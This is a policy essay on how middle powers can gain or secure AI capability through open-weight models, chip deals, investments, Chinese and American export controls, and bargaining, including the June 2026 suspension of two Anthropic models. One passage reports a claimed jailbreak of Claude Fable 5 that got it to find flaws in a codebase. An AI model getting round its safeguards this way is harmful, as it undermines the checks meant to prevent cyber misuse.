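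In September 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and G42 released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5. They claimed that it could compete with much larger models, but researchers at ETH Zurich objected that some of the problems used to test it had also been in its training data. MBZUAI then trained its own 70-billion-parameter base model from scratch, and in January 2026 it released a second version of K2 Think built on that model.

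MBZUAI practised post-training on a good Chinese model before using computing power to train its own base model, which makes sense for a small team. The second version also removed a dependence on Alibaba that could have become awkward, given the UAE's promises to Washington about China.

Saudi Arabia and Qatar have concentrated on Arabic-language models. Saudi Arabia's Humain offers ALLaM, a 34-billion-parameter model. Qatar's Fanar project began with one small model trained from scratch and another adapted from Google's Gemma. Counterpoint expected Fanar 3.0 before the end of 2026.

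MBZUAI's base model, the largest of these recent ones, is a fortieth the size of Kimi K3. The Gulf teams can train models, but they haven't shown that they can manage a run on tens of thousands of chips. They built most of these models before the larger chip approvals, so the models are weak evidence of what the teams could do with more hardware.

### What does a stake in an AI company buy?

A Gulf state can also buy part of a leading AI company without needing researchers of its own. MGX joined funding rounds for OpenAI in October 2024, Elon Musk's xAI in December 2024 and Anthropic in February 2026. The Qatar Investment Authority invested in xAI in December 2024 and in Anthropic in September 2025. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026, shortly before SpaceX took over the company, and Humain's holding became SpaceX shares.

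These investors certainly get a share of any returns. Their stakes are a financial hedge, because if automated research makes the leading companies far more valuable, the investors gain even if their own countries fall behind. The $10 billion that Qai might spend on 100,000 chips would have bought about 2.6% of Anthropic at the $380 billion valuation of its February 2026 funding round.

A holding of that size gives little control. None of the announcements of these investments mentioned a board seat for a Gulf fund. Anthropic also set up a trust with no financial interest in the company to choose a majority of its directors. But investors can also have informal influence. In a 2025 memo to staff that *Wired* published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would seek purely financial investment from the Gulf but worried that hopes of further money could give the investors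 some soft power.

Owning a stake in an AI company doesn't guarantee access to its models either. When Anthropic suspended two models under export controls in June 2026, the suspension applied equally in countries whose funds owned Anthropic shares, because neither a shareholder nor the company can exempt a country from American law.

Investment may do more to secure chips. The July rule cites over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States among its reasons for treating the UAE well, and it promises favourable review for MGX, an investment fund. The October 2025 approvals were also tied to Emirati investment. But the UAE obtained these benefits through negotiations between governments, and might have obtained them without shares in any AI company.

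### Could the Gulf buy chips and let models do the research?

In the growth model, automated researchers add most where chips are plentiful and people are scarce. The Gulf states could come closer to these conditions than any other middle power. In 2025, the UAE and Saudi Arabia were each approved for 35,000 chips, or 11 per identified AI researcher in the UAE and 10 in Saudi Arabia. Mistral has financed 13,800 chips, less than one per identified AI researcher in France. These ratios are rough because the Gulf figures are upper limits and France has other chips.

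If Qai bought all 100,000 of its chips and used them only for research, half of them could hold 6,250 copies of Kimi K3, twice the number of AI researchers identified in the UAE. The other half, if they were Nvidia Blackwells, could run about 150 experiments a day, each as large as the OpenRSI sample task.

People would still have to judge the results. If each experiment took a specialist a day to check, Qai would need about 150 specialists. Leicht budgets $3.3 million a year for each experienced engineer. At that rate, the specialists would cost about $500 million a year, roughly 5% of the price of the chips and data centres. So a small local research community is less of an obstacle than it looks, as long as the state can recruit abroad.

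Recruiting researchers may be harder than paying them. The UAE gained a net 31 identified researchers in 2025 and Saudi Arabia gained 37, so Qai would be trying to attract more than twice as many as the two countries gained together. The war makes recruiting harder still. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, told Reuters that the war had been an "economic earthquake" for states that had long marketed themselves as safe havens.

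The state would also give up a lot of income by using the chips itself. At 2026 rental prices, 100,000 Blackwells would earn roughly $4 billion to $9 billion a year if customers rented all of them year-round. Renting them to an American company would bring in that money without requiring researchers, and it would please Washington. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, has presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE. For a country that wants to replace oil revenue, renting out the chips may be a better use of them than a research programme with uncertain results.

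American licences could also affect which models a Gulf programme uses. The best model available for download is Chinese, and the UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China. That promise doesn't seem to have ruled out downloads, since MBZUAI released its Qwen-based model four months after the deal. The Commerce Department's summary of the Qatari terms covers physical access, remote access and checks on customers, but not which models the chips may run. If Washington objected to Chinese models, a Gulf laboratory would have to use American downloadable models, which lag further behind the frontier.

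Even without these problems, the Gulf states would not reach the frontier this way. In December 2025, OpenAI had about seven times the computing power of 100,000 Blackwells. If its computing power keeps tripling every year until the end of 2028, OpenAI will have about 60 times as much as Qai, even if Qai's chips are three times as powerful as today's.

A more modest programme would suit these states better. They could run each new open model on chips owned by a government agency, adapt it for Arabic and for industries such as energy, and have automated researchers improve those adaptations. This would need hundreds or thousands of chips rather than 100,000, so it would take little from the rental business. It would also fit the UAE's plan to spread out its data centres, because copies of an open model, unlike the chips in a large training run, don't have to share a site. If an attack destroyed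 one data centre, the copies in the others could keep running.

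## Will strong models keep being released openly?

Strong models will probably keep being released openly, but the best ones may come out later and from fewer companies. A Gulf laboratory or a Korean ministry that builds on a downloaded model is counting on a better one to follow. In 2026 the strongest open models came from a handful of Chinese companies. In October China drafted export controls that cover such models, and in November the United States restricted the overseas chips that these companies rent.

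### A stock of old models and a flow of new ones

Nobody can take back published weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in favour of open models, concedes that developers lose control of a model once they release it, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Storing a copy is easy, since even Kimi K3 fits on one ordinary hard drive.

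No foreign government can take away the models a country has already downloaded, but a developer or its government can stop new releases at any time. If no better open model appeared for a year after 3 December 2026, the lag would grow from 93 days to 458. A country could try to improve the models it has, but the growth model suggests that a country with few chips would gain only a few per cent in the first year.

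An ageing stock of models matters more for some uses than for others. A model that summarises patient records will do it just as well next year, and one that does AI research will still work too, but rivals will have better research models. In cyber defence, a bank that wants only a domestic fallback may still face attackers with the newest models. Defenders need models about as capable as the attackers', according to the industry letter, and a stock can't guarantee that for long.

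### Why do companies give models away?

Few companies have a good financial reason to keep releasing strong models openly, according to Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*. It attributes most of the open releases of 2025 to "hope, principle, or generosity". But some companies do have commercial motives, and these are a better guide to which releases will continue.

Companies most often release models openly to reach more users. One good model can attract many users without a sales force or a marketing campaign. Many of these users then pay for the company's own service, because running a large model yourself is inconvenient. Interconnects reports strong demand for the coding subscriptions of Moonshot and Z.ai, even though anyone can download their models.

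A company that is short of chips also loses less by publishing its models. Customers with their own hardware can run Kimi K3, for example, without using Moonshot's scarce chips. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), one reason Beijing supports open models is that they partly make up for China's shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their hardware for. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues) traces the Chinese interest in open models to late 2022, when the first American chip controls and ChatGPT arrived within two months of each other.

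Nvidia gains from open models because people need chips to run them. If it spent $1 billion on a model and kept half of any extra sales as profit, the model would pay for itself by generating $2 billion in extra sales, about 0.2% of what the world spends each year on AI chips and data centres. Interconnects calls this the one great reason to be open and identifies no other company that has it. Amazon, which rents out computing power, may have a weaker form of this reason.

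Releasing models openly can also benefit a company more slowly, by making its models a standard. Programmers who build their tools around one company's models are more likely to use its next one. Governments also care about standards. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* describes open AI as something Beijing has promoted for years to expand its influence abroad.

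Releasing models openly becomes unprofitable when training costs more than these indirect returns bring in. A sub-frontier developer now needs roughly $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion a year for research computing. If it sold subscriptions at $20 a month and kept half, it would need more than 8 million subscribers to recover $1 billion. Unless the licence forbids it, anyone with chips can also offer an open developer's model at a lower price. A closed company has larger costs to recover, but its rivals can't sell the identical model.

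The motive also weakens as a developer catches up. A follower that publishes a model hurts the leaders' sales more than its own, but if it took the lead, it would be giving away the most valuable product on the market.

Interconnects predicted that companies would become less open, that the remaining developers of large open models would consolidate into the best few, and that the gap to closed models would grow during 2026. The last prediction looks wrong so far, because by Raschka's measure the best open model was still only about three months behind in December. But open models compare less favorably on tests with private questions. The prediction of consolidation is harder to dismiss because it depends on costs that are still rising.

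### What China has proposed

Since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, observers have predicted that Beijing would eventually end the openness of its AI industry. Chinese companies kept releasing open models, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in a speech in Shanghai. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against reading too much into that line, because Xi's next point was about security and control. Webster thinks the government wants openness as well as security and control, and hadn't yet decided how to balance them.

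There were signs of a tougher policy that month. Reuters reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Cheung and Wang saw a tiered system emerging, in which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China.

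On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Twenty-three are in AI and cover large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in biomedicine and solar power.

The commerce ministry explained how the rules would apply to AI in an interview, CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The table combines the ministry's answers with the text of the draft.

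| What a Chinese company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sell access to a restricted model through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Put a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Keep offering technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Publish a new restricted model openly | Licence needed, but automatic |
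| Run a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Licence needed, possibly automatic |
| Install a restricted model in a foreign customer's data centre | Licence needed |
| Export a prohibited technology, such as AI that writes malicious code | Banned |

The draft is therefore most restrictive for a government that wants a Chinese company to install a strong model in the government's data centre. It could download the model without a licence once the developer had published it. It could also use the model online, but then the developer could cut off its access.

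Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) translates the annex, which sets out three ways for a large model to count as restricted:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The first threshold is about the same as the one Schwab and colleagues use to identify frontier developers. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would be covered by the second if it were not already public. Most national models are far too small to meet either threshold, so the draft covers the kind of model a middle power would most want to download, but not smaller ones.

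A model would no longer meet the top-ten test once ten better ones existed, so if Beijing ever withdrew the automatic licences, it could hold back a model until then. A six-month delay would turn a three-month lag into a nine-month one. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, the leader would then have 5.6 times the effective compute of the best open model, instead of 1.8 times.

The draft also restricts the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. Middle powers are short of people who know how to run such clusters, and the restriction would make it harder for them to hire a Chinese company to build one.

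### How much would the draft change?

Chinese officials say the new export controls will restrict very little. The commerce ministry told CCTV News that companies could still export the vast majority of AI technologies freely, and that it would approve open releases almost as soon as developers reported them. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who say the control list keeps core technologies from leaking out without blocking lawful trade.

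But Chinese developers have so far been able to publish strong models without an export licence. Under the draft they would need one, and the ministry would know about each release in advance. Token Runner stresses that new open releases are not exempt. The ministry could grant licences automatically one year and slowly the next without changing the list. The controls don't apply to anything already public, so Beijing can stop a model from spreading only before it is published.

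The ministry also promises extra help with exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization when they share technology or build each other's AI capacity. If automatic licences for open releases ended, Beijing could still supply selected partners. It can't favour partners this way with a published model, because anyone can download it.

Although the list is still a draft, since 16 October companies have had to register before exporting any technology on it, and they must also register exports they had begun but not completed. This requirement lasts until the final list takes effect. Companies must state the technology's sender, recipient, destination, use and expected price. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* confirms that licensing Chinese technology for use abroad counts as an export.

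Companies have been quick to register. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day. On 4 November, 19 days after the draft came out, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which were the best available for download.

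These releases suggest that Beijing is not trying to stop open models now. They are weaker evidence of how it would treat a much stronger one, because registering is not the same as applying for a licence. The ministries had published no final list by 28 October, when Token Runner checked, and the public could comment until 15 November. A middle power should check whether the final text keeps automatic licences for open releases and whether it lets the ministry suspend them for a particular model.

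### Could a shortage of chips slow the releases?

The American rule on chips that Chinese developers rent overseas may have a larger effect than the Chinese draft. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* calls it the biggest move on technology controls of Donald Trump's second term. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

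Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, November 2026). People close to Moonshot have a reason to make the rule sound harmful, but the estimate is easy to believe because the company was already short of chips in July.

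Suppose a country used only Moonshot's models, and each new model was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was. With a release every six months, the country's lag would average about five months and peak at about eight. With one release a year, it would average about eight months and peak at about fourteen. Other developers can fill the gaps between Moonshot's releases, but the rule affects every Chinese company that rents American chips.

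New models would probably also start further behind. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement, including action against smuggling and an end to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, would double the American advantage in computing power in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. In the growth model, with computing power tripling each year, such a doubling eventually adds about seven and a half months to the lag of a developer that learns nothing from abroad, and half as much to the lag of one that can copy all the leader's methods. Chinese companies fall between these two cases because they learn a lot from published research and distillation.

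Much depends on enforcement and on how fast China can make its own chips.

| American policy | Advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells China access to chips through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforces strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These are Rhodium Group's scenarios, and it thinks a muddle between the two policies is most likely. Chinese developers are also used to working with too few chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes the shortage as something they now manage rather than a crisis, though their engineers spend a lot of time adapting models to Chinese hardware.

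A chip shortage may give a company more reason to release its models openly, since customers it can't serve could then run the models themselves. But the shortage also leaves the company with fewer good models to release. The rule's effects will take time to appear, and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is no evidence about them, because its weights came out two weeks before the rule took effect.

### Could American models replace the Chinese ones?

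American open models could replace some of what Chinese models provide, but with a longer lag. When Amazon released Ergo, the best American open model, on 1 December, it was almost twice as far behind the frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) attributes the American preference for closed models partly to security and to AI's importance to the US military. It also points to signs of change, such as Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5.

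Suppliers of open models can change course quickly, as Meta did. Its Llama was the most common base for national models, but the company said its later model, Muse Spark, was unsuitable for open release. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has nevertheless called for the United States to lower its barriers to open models so that they can compete with Chinese ones.

Meta also signed the industry letter of 24 July, along with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign. The letter calls on the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared training data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It does not commit the signatories to publishing anything. It also recommends that organisations use frontier models only for the hardest problems and cheaper, specialised models for everything else, which suits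 a company that sells its frontier models and gives its specialised ones away.

Nvidia has the best commercial reason to keep releasing open models, but its support for them may depend on who runs the company. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had led that support, resigned in November at the board's request, according to Rhodium Group.

American law is not the main obstacle to open releases. Cheung and Wang find that the United States has no legal tools for regulating weights once a developer has published them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks if they apply at stages that a government can control. The supply of chips is an obvious example.

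Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. In September they introduced a bill that would pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). Such a pause would stop new American open models along with closed ones, but it wouldn't affect models that people had already downloaded.

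### Would anyone publish a model that could do all of AI research?

No developer has yet had to decide whether to openly release a model that can carry out AI research from the first idea to the finished successor. Such a model would be far more valuable than a coding assistant, and its developer might earn more by using it than by selling it. Releasing it would also help the richest rivals most, because they have the most chips to run it on. A Chinese developer, for example, would be giving Anthropic and OpenAI a tool they could use better than the developer itself could. This would matter less if those companies already had a model as good.

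Governments would also object. The Chinese draft already restricts advanced agent systems, with thresholds that include 60 agents working at once, which a team of automated researchers could easily exceed. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Beijing has been worried about the ability of models like Anthropic's Mythos to speed up cyberattacks, and that the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September. If the two ever agreed to slow AI development, they would have good reason to limit open releases too, because nobody can enforce a slowdown on models that anyone can download and improve.

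Some developers still have reasons to publish strong models. An automated researcher needs chips to run, so a developer with few of them can't get the full value from keeping it secret. It might prefer to let outside laboratories improve the model and then use what they learn. Nvidia might publish one to sell more chips, and few products could increase its sales more, because every buyer would want to run as many copies as its chips could hold. A company that had fallen behind might also publish to stop a leader from charging whatever it liked.

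A developer might also not recognise when its models have become able to automate research. Rhodium Group treats AI's contribution to building its successors as a spectrum rather than a single threshold. Each release would be somewhat better at research than the one before, so a company that had published its earlier models would need a reason to withhold the next. Governments may provide one, but developers have kept publishing their models through almost two years of predictions that they would stop.

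Developers seem most likely to keep releasing strong research models openly, but only after the leaders have moved on to better ones, and perhaps after Beijing has reviewed them. Middle powers could tolerate this delay at the current pace of AI progress. It would hurt them much more during a rapid acceleration, when a model held back for six months might be several generations old by the time it came out.

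If a fully automated AI researcher were released openly, a middle power could use it to build its successor instead of waiting for foreign releases, although progress would still be slow with few chips. That one release could be worth more to the country than all the earlier ones together. It is also the release that a developer or its government would have the strongest reasons to hold back.

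## Do open models give a middle power bargaining power or a new dependence?

Open models give a middle power both bargaining power and a new dependence. A country that can run a good open model has less reason to pay a high price for a better one, and it loses less if a foreign supplier cuts it off. But the best open models come from China, and they lose their value in a negotiation once newer ones stop arriving. Governments had to think seriously about this in June 2026, when the United States ended foreign access to two American models.

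### What happened in June 2026?

According to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the cut-off. On 9 June the company launched Claude Fable 5, a more limited version for the public. The next day a well-known figure on X claimed to have found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards.

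On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to end all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Sorting the users of a shared cloud service by nationality was impractical, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. By several accounts, including Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026), this was the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips.

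The order did not explain the security concern. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reported that officials had found ways to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic understood the problem to be one narrow jailbreak, essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find without a jailbreak. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Most of the public detail comes from the company, which had an interest in playing down the danger.

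Access to OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, was also limited. Winter-Levy writes that the government barred the model's public release, but elsewhere says more cautiously that the administration "appeared to strong-arm" the company into limiting access.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June after a security review, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began to return on 1 July. The government later removed the limits on OpenAI too.

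Close allies fared no better than other countries. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy among the countries that lost access despite sharing intelligence with Washington. It also reports that the French and German intelligence agencies now work with European AI companies. The order may not have been the cause, since agencies rarely choose a supplier in a week. The headline of Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) called the episode a "wake-up call".

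The order probably did little practical damage. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few organisations could have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Most customers who needed a substitute could choose from several closed models, so they did not need an open one. The order would have done much more damage if it had come a year after launch or covered every American frontier model.

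It could also affect organizations that aren't Anthropic's customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a law firm's analysis, warns that companies may have to prevent foreigners from using controlled models through internal tools, autonomous agents or any other system that passes requests to those models. A foreign hospital could therefore lose part of a software product it uses, even if it never signed a contract with an AI company.

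### How does a free model change the price of a better one?

In economics, a party's outside option is what it can fall back on if a negotiation fails. The mathematician John Nash worked out how two bargainers might split the gains from a deal, given what each would have without one.

Suppose a country values a year of frontier access at V and its fallback at F. The seller earns nothing if there is no deal, and serving the country costs it nothing. At a price p, the country gains V − F − p from the deal and the seller gains p. Nash's solution is the price that makes the product of the two gains, (V − F − p) × p, as large as possible. That price is:

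p = (V − F) / 2

The two sides split equally whatever the frontier model adds to the fallback.

| Value of frontier access | Value of fallback | Price | What the country keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 460 | 540 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 100 | 900 |

A free open model worth 80 cuts the price from 50 to 10, even if the country never uses it. If frontier access becomes worth 1,000 and the open model doesn't improve, the price rises to 460. Without the open model the price would be 500, so the country still saves 40, but its discount has fallen from 80% to 8%. The country is better off than before in absolute terms, but it pays nearly half of the technology's value and has far more to lose if talks break down.

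AI companies mostly publish one price for everybody, so open models help buyers more through market competition than through negotiation. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that open models limit what frontier companies can charge. Their example is MiniMax M2.5, the most used Chinese model at the time, which cost $1.15 per million output tokens when Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. Even a country with no AI programme benefits from this limit. However, Anthropic charged almost 22 times as much and still told investors to expect $10.9 billion in second-quarter revenue, which shows that many buyers did not consider the cheaper model a close substitute.

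### What does the example leave out?

In June 2026 a country couldn't have bought access at any price, because Anthropic's government wouldn't let it sell, even though Anthropic wanted to. In that situation a fallback gives the country no influence over the decision and only leaves it with 80 instead of nothing.

A government can also make threats unrelated to AI, such as tariffs or a loss of military support, and an open model doesn't protect a country from these. Suppose Washington bargains on behalf of its companies and threatens tariffs that would cost the country 60 and the United States 10. Without a deal, the country would have 80 − 60 = 20, and the American side would be down 10. With a frontier worth 100, the price that splits the gains equally rises from 10 to 35. Instead of money, the country might offer something like a vote at the United Nations or a weaker law on digital services.

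The fallback may depend on another foreign government. Suppose the value of the frontier doubles to 200 in a year. If open models keep pace, the fallback is worth 160, the price is 20, and the country keeps 180. If releases stop, the fallback is still worth 80, the price is 60, and the country keeps 140. The new releases are therefore worth 40 to the country, and anyone who could withhold them could ask for concessions worth up to 40. China's draft export controls would give Beijing more say over such releases, though it couldn't withhold an open release from one country alone.

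### How do Carnegie's four scenarios change the answer?

Winter-Levy and his colleagues argue that a middle power's strategy should depend on how fast the frontier moves and on the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the leading systems are than cheap substitutes such as open models. Fast or slow progress, combined with a large or small premium, makes four scenarios. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. The positions of the other three in the table below are inferred from their names. The last column considers what open models that can do AI research would mean for each scenario.

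| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Likely value of an open research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Small, because the leaders' automated researchers are better and far more numerous |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Large, for countries with chips to run it and institutions that change quickly |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Moderate, because a country outside the top tier has time to rebuild known methods |
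| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Modest, mainly as a cheap way to adapt models for local industries |

In Chokepoint World, a few companies with enormous computing power pull ahead of the rest, protect their secrets and learn to block distillation. The United States keeps its lead in chips and has the means and motive to restrict its best models. Allied governments might negotiate access for their own agencies, but the public would get much less. Leicht argues similarly in his roadmap for middle powers that trade ties are enough to secure access while AI is mainly a civilian technology, but not once countries need near-frontier models to defend themselves and the states that have such models guard them.

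Research automation could push the world into this scenario. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that if advanced models can speed up AI development, and development still takes huge amounts of computing power, middle powers "will never be able to catch up". *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, says open models keep closing the gap within months and calls this the great equaliser, "for now". Stanford FSI goes further and says the period in which American leadership can shape the spread of AI is narrow and probably shrinking.

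Evidence from late 2026 points to fast progress, at least at Anthropic, but is less clear about the premium. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind on a general index, yet did little more than half as well as GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work. The premium can also vary within a country, whose tax office may gain almost nothing from a frontier model while its cyber defence agency needs one badly. A government would do better to estimate the premium separately for each important use than to rely on one scenario for the whole economy.

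### Can a country secure access with contracts and data centres?

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* proposes treating frontier AI as a strategic import. Ordinary subscriptions are inadequate because young companies keep changing their prices and products, and customers can rarely enforce the terms. Leicht wants governments to sign long-term framework agreements with the developers, covering the state's own use and the conditions for private firms. OpenAI's Stargate deals with individual countries are a start, but most are too small to supply a national economy. A British-American technology agreement was a step in the right direction but then stalled.

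He distinguishes three risks, and an open model helps with them to different degrees.

| Risk | Leicht's remedy | What an open model adds |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier raises prices or withholds its best version | Contracts and software that make it easy to switch | A cheap substitute for work that doesn't need the frontier |
| The supplier runs short of chips and serves others first | Suppliers in several countries, and some domestic chips | Nothing, unless the country has chips of its own |
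| The supplier cuts the country off | Secure data centres, and a weaker allied model in reserve | A fallback that no foreign government can switch off |

Leicht considers open models an unreliable source of frontier AI, partly because China might stop publishing them once other countries depend on them. He also argues that nobody can stockpile AI capability. This is only partly true of open models, since a country can store the weights indefinitely but not the computing power to run them.

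Tom Davidson of Forethought suggests that a middle power build secure data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access to their best models. Having capacity abroad would also give the companies more bargaining power with their own government. Davidson further suggests that the middle power buy large stakes in the companies and use frontier AI so widely that cutting off access would cost them a lot of revenue.

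The June order shows a weakness in this deal, since an American company can provide access only as long as its government allows it. The order applied to users based on their nationality, so it would have covered a European ministry even if the model had been running on chips in Europe.

An open model could make the deal stronger. A contract might give the host country the right to take over some of the chips if access ended. The country could then run its stored open model on them, but without any model it could not put them to use. Even a tenth of the first 200-megawatt phase of Stargate UAE would have the computing power of about 25,000 H100s, enough for a serious national service. The US government might refuse to license chips for a data centre on those terms, and if the host seized them without such a clause, it would probably be unable to buy more.

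Davidson argues more broadly that the United States needs its allies' chips, chipmaking equipment, and diplomatic and military support to stay ahead of China. If Washington denied them frontier AI, he argues, they should be willing to supply China instead. He admits that this is far outside what politicians now consider acceptable. It would also be an odd threat for countries that fear China more than they fear losing an AI model, and they would gain nothing from it if nobody believed them.

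Davidson also takes seriously the risk that allies will lose their bargaining power later, since a United States with vastly superior AI might no longer need the countries that helped it get there. For a world in which ordinary contracts have stopped working, he suggests that allies could demand the means to destroy American data centres if access ended, and that they should press for advanced AI that refuses to help one country crush others. The first proposal would be extraordinarily dangerous and the second, as he says, would be very hard to verify.

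### Is buying access a form of vassalage?

EuroStack (2026), a campaign for European digital infrastructure associated with the economist Cristina Caffarra, argues that deals for access to foreign AI deepen Europe's dependence. Responding to the *Foreign Policy* article "Europe Will Never Be an AI Superpower", it accused European "AI maximalists" of recommending that Europe sink further into the role of "tech vassal and colony" for the sake of access. On this view, each deal sends money abroad that could have paid for European companies, and the lack of European companies then becomes the argument for the next deal.

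Leicht replies that a bad national model can do more harm than a foreign one. A government that has invested heavily in a domestic champion doesn't want to admit failure, so it waits another year, and may push ministries and firms to use an inferior product in the meantime. He jokes that French civil servants spend the first five minutes of meetings failing to log into the official video service, then phone each other. He thinks the same mistake with AI would put whole industries at a disadvantage.

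In his Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman says that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. The Austrian institute argues that no state outside the United States and China can secure every layer of the technology, however much it spends, so these states can only choose between forms of "managed dependency". Brookings is a little more hopeful and thinks middle powers can preserve meaningful agency if they act together.

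"Vassal" is a fair word for a country that must accept whatever terms it is offered, but not for a buyer that has an alternative, even if its bargaining position is weak. EuroStack's objection is therefore sound against an access deal that leaves a country without domestic chips or people who can run a model. It is much weaker against a country that buys frontier access while keeping an open model in working order, which doesn't require a European competitor to OpenAI.

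The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) advises governments to invest in software tools and datasets for AI, shared tests, and public procurement rules that favour open standards, rather than in training national models from scratch, because those models soon fall behind. It argues that most of the economic value will come from adapting and using models. Countries that agree on common standards could also buy together and get better terms.

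One of the institute's main examples is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The institute attributes much of the tool's success to the software around the model rather than the model alone. That supports the case for investing in tools, but Anthropic built that software itself and profits from it. A frontier company can also compete in the software around its models, and it knows what its next model will be able to do.

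The institute says its advice would hold even if the gap between open and closed models widened, because adoption would still depend on efficiency and adaptability. This is convincing for a hospital or a tax office, but less so for AI research, where good tools around an old model may not make up for a rival's much better model and larger supply of chips.

### What is a fallback model worth?

The June cut-off lasted 18 days. If a year of frontier access is worth 100, a country would lose about 5 in that time without a fallback, and about 1 with a fallback worth 80 a year. A fallback is hardly worth having for a cut-off that short. In a year-long cut-off, the country would lose 100 without the fallback and 20 with it.

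Dubach's *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?* treats dependence as an insurance problem because it is cheap and harmless most of the time but catastrophic in a bad year. As he puts it, "nobody prices flood insurance from the average year". He adds that a country that downloads a model still depends on cloud services, updates and advanced chips, none of which it can easily replace.

The fallback only helps if it is already running when an emergency starts. Buying and installing chips takes weeks at best, so a copy of Kimi K3 on a disk would not have helped a ministry during those 18 days. The ministry also needs staff who have practised switching over, and software that works with either model. In normal times, it can use the chips for confidential work or experiments.

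Some people want a sovereign fallback model, trained at home or by a close ally. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht suggests that European allies might jointly keep a company like Mistral going as a fallback, but in *The Moonshot* he dismisses any model that merely follows the frontier as useless.

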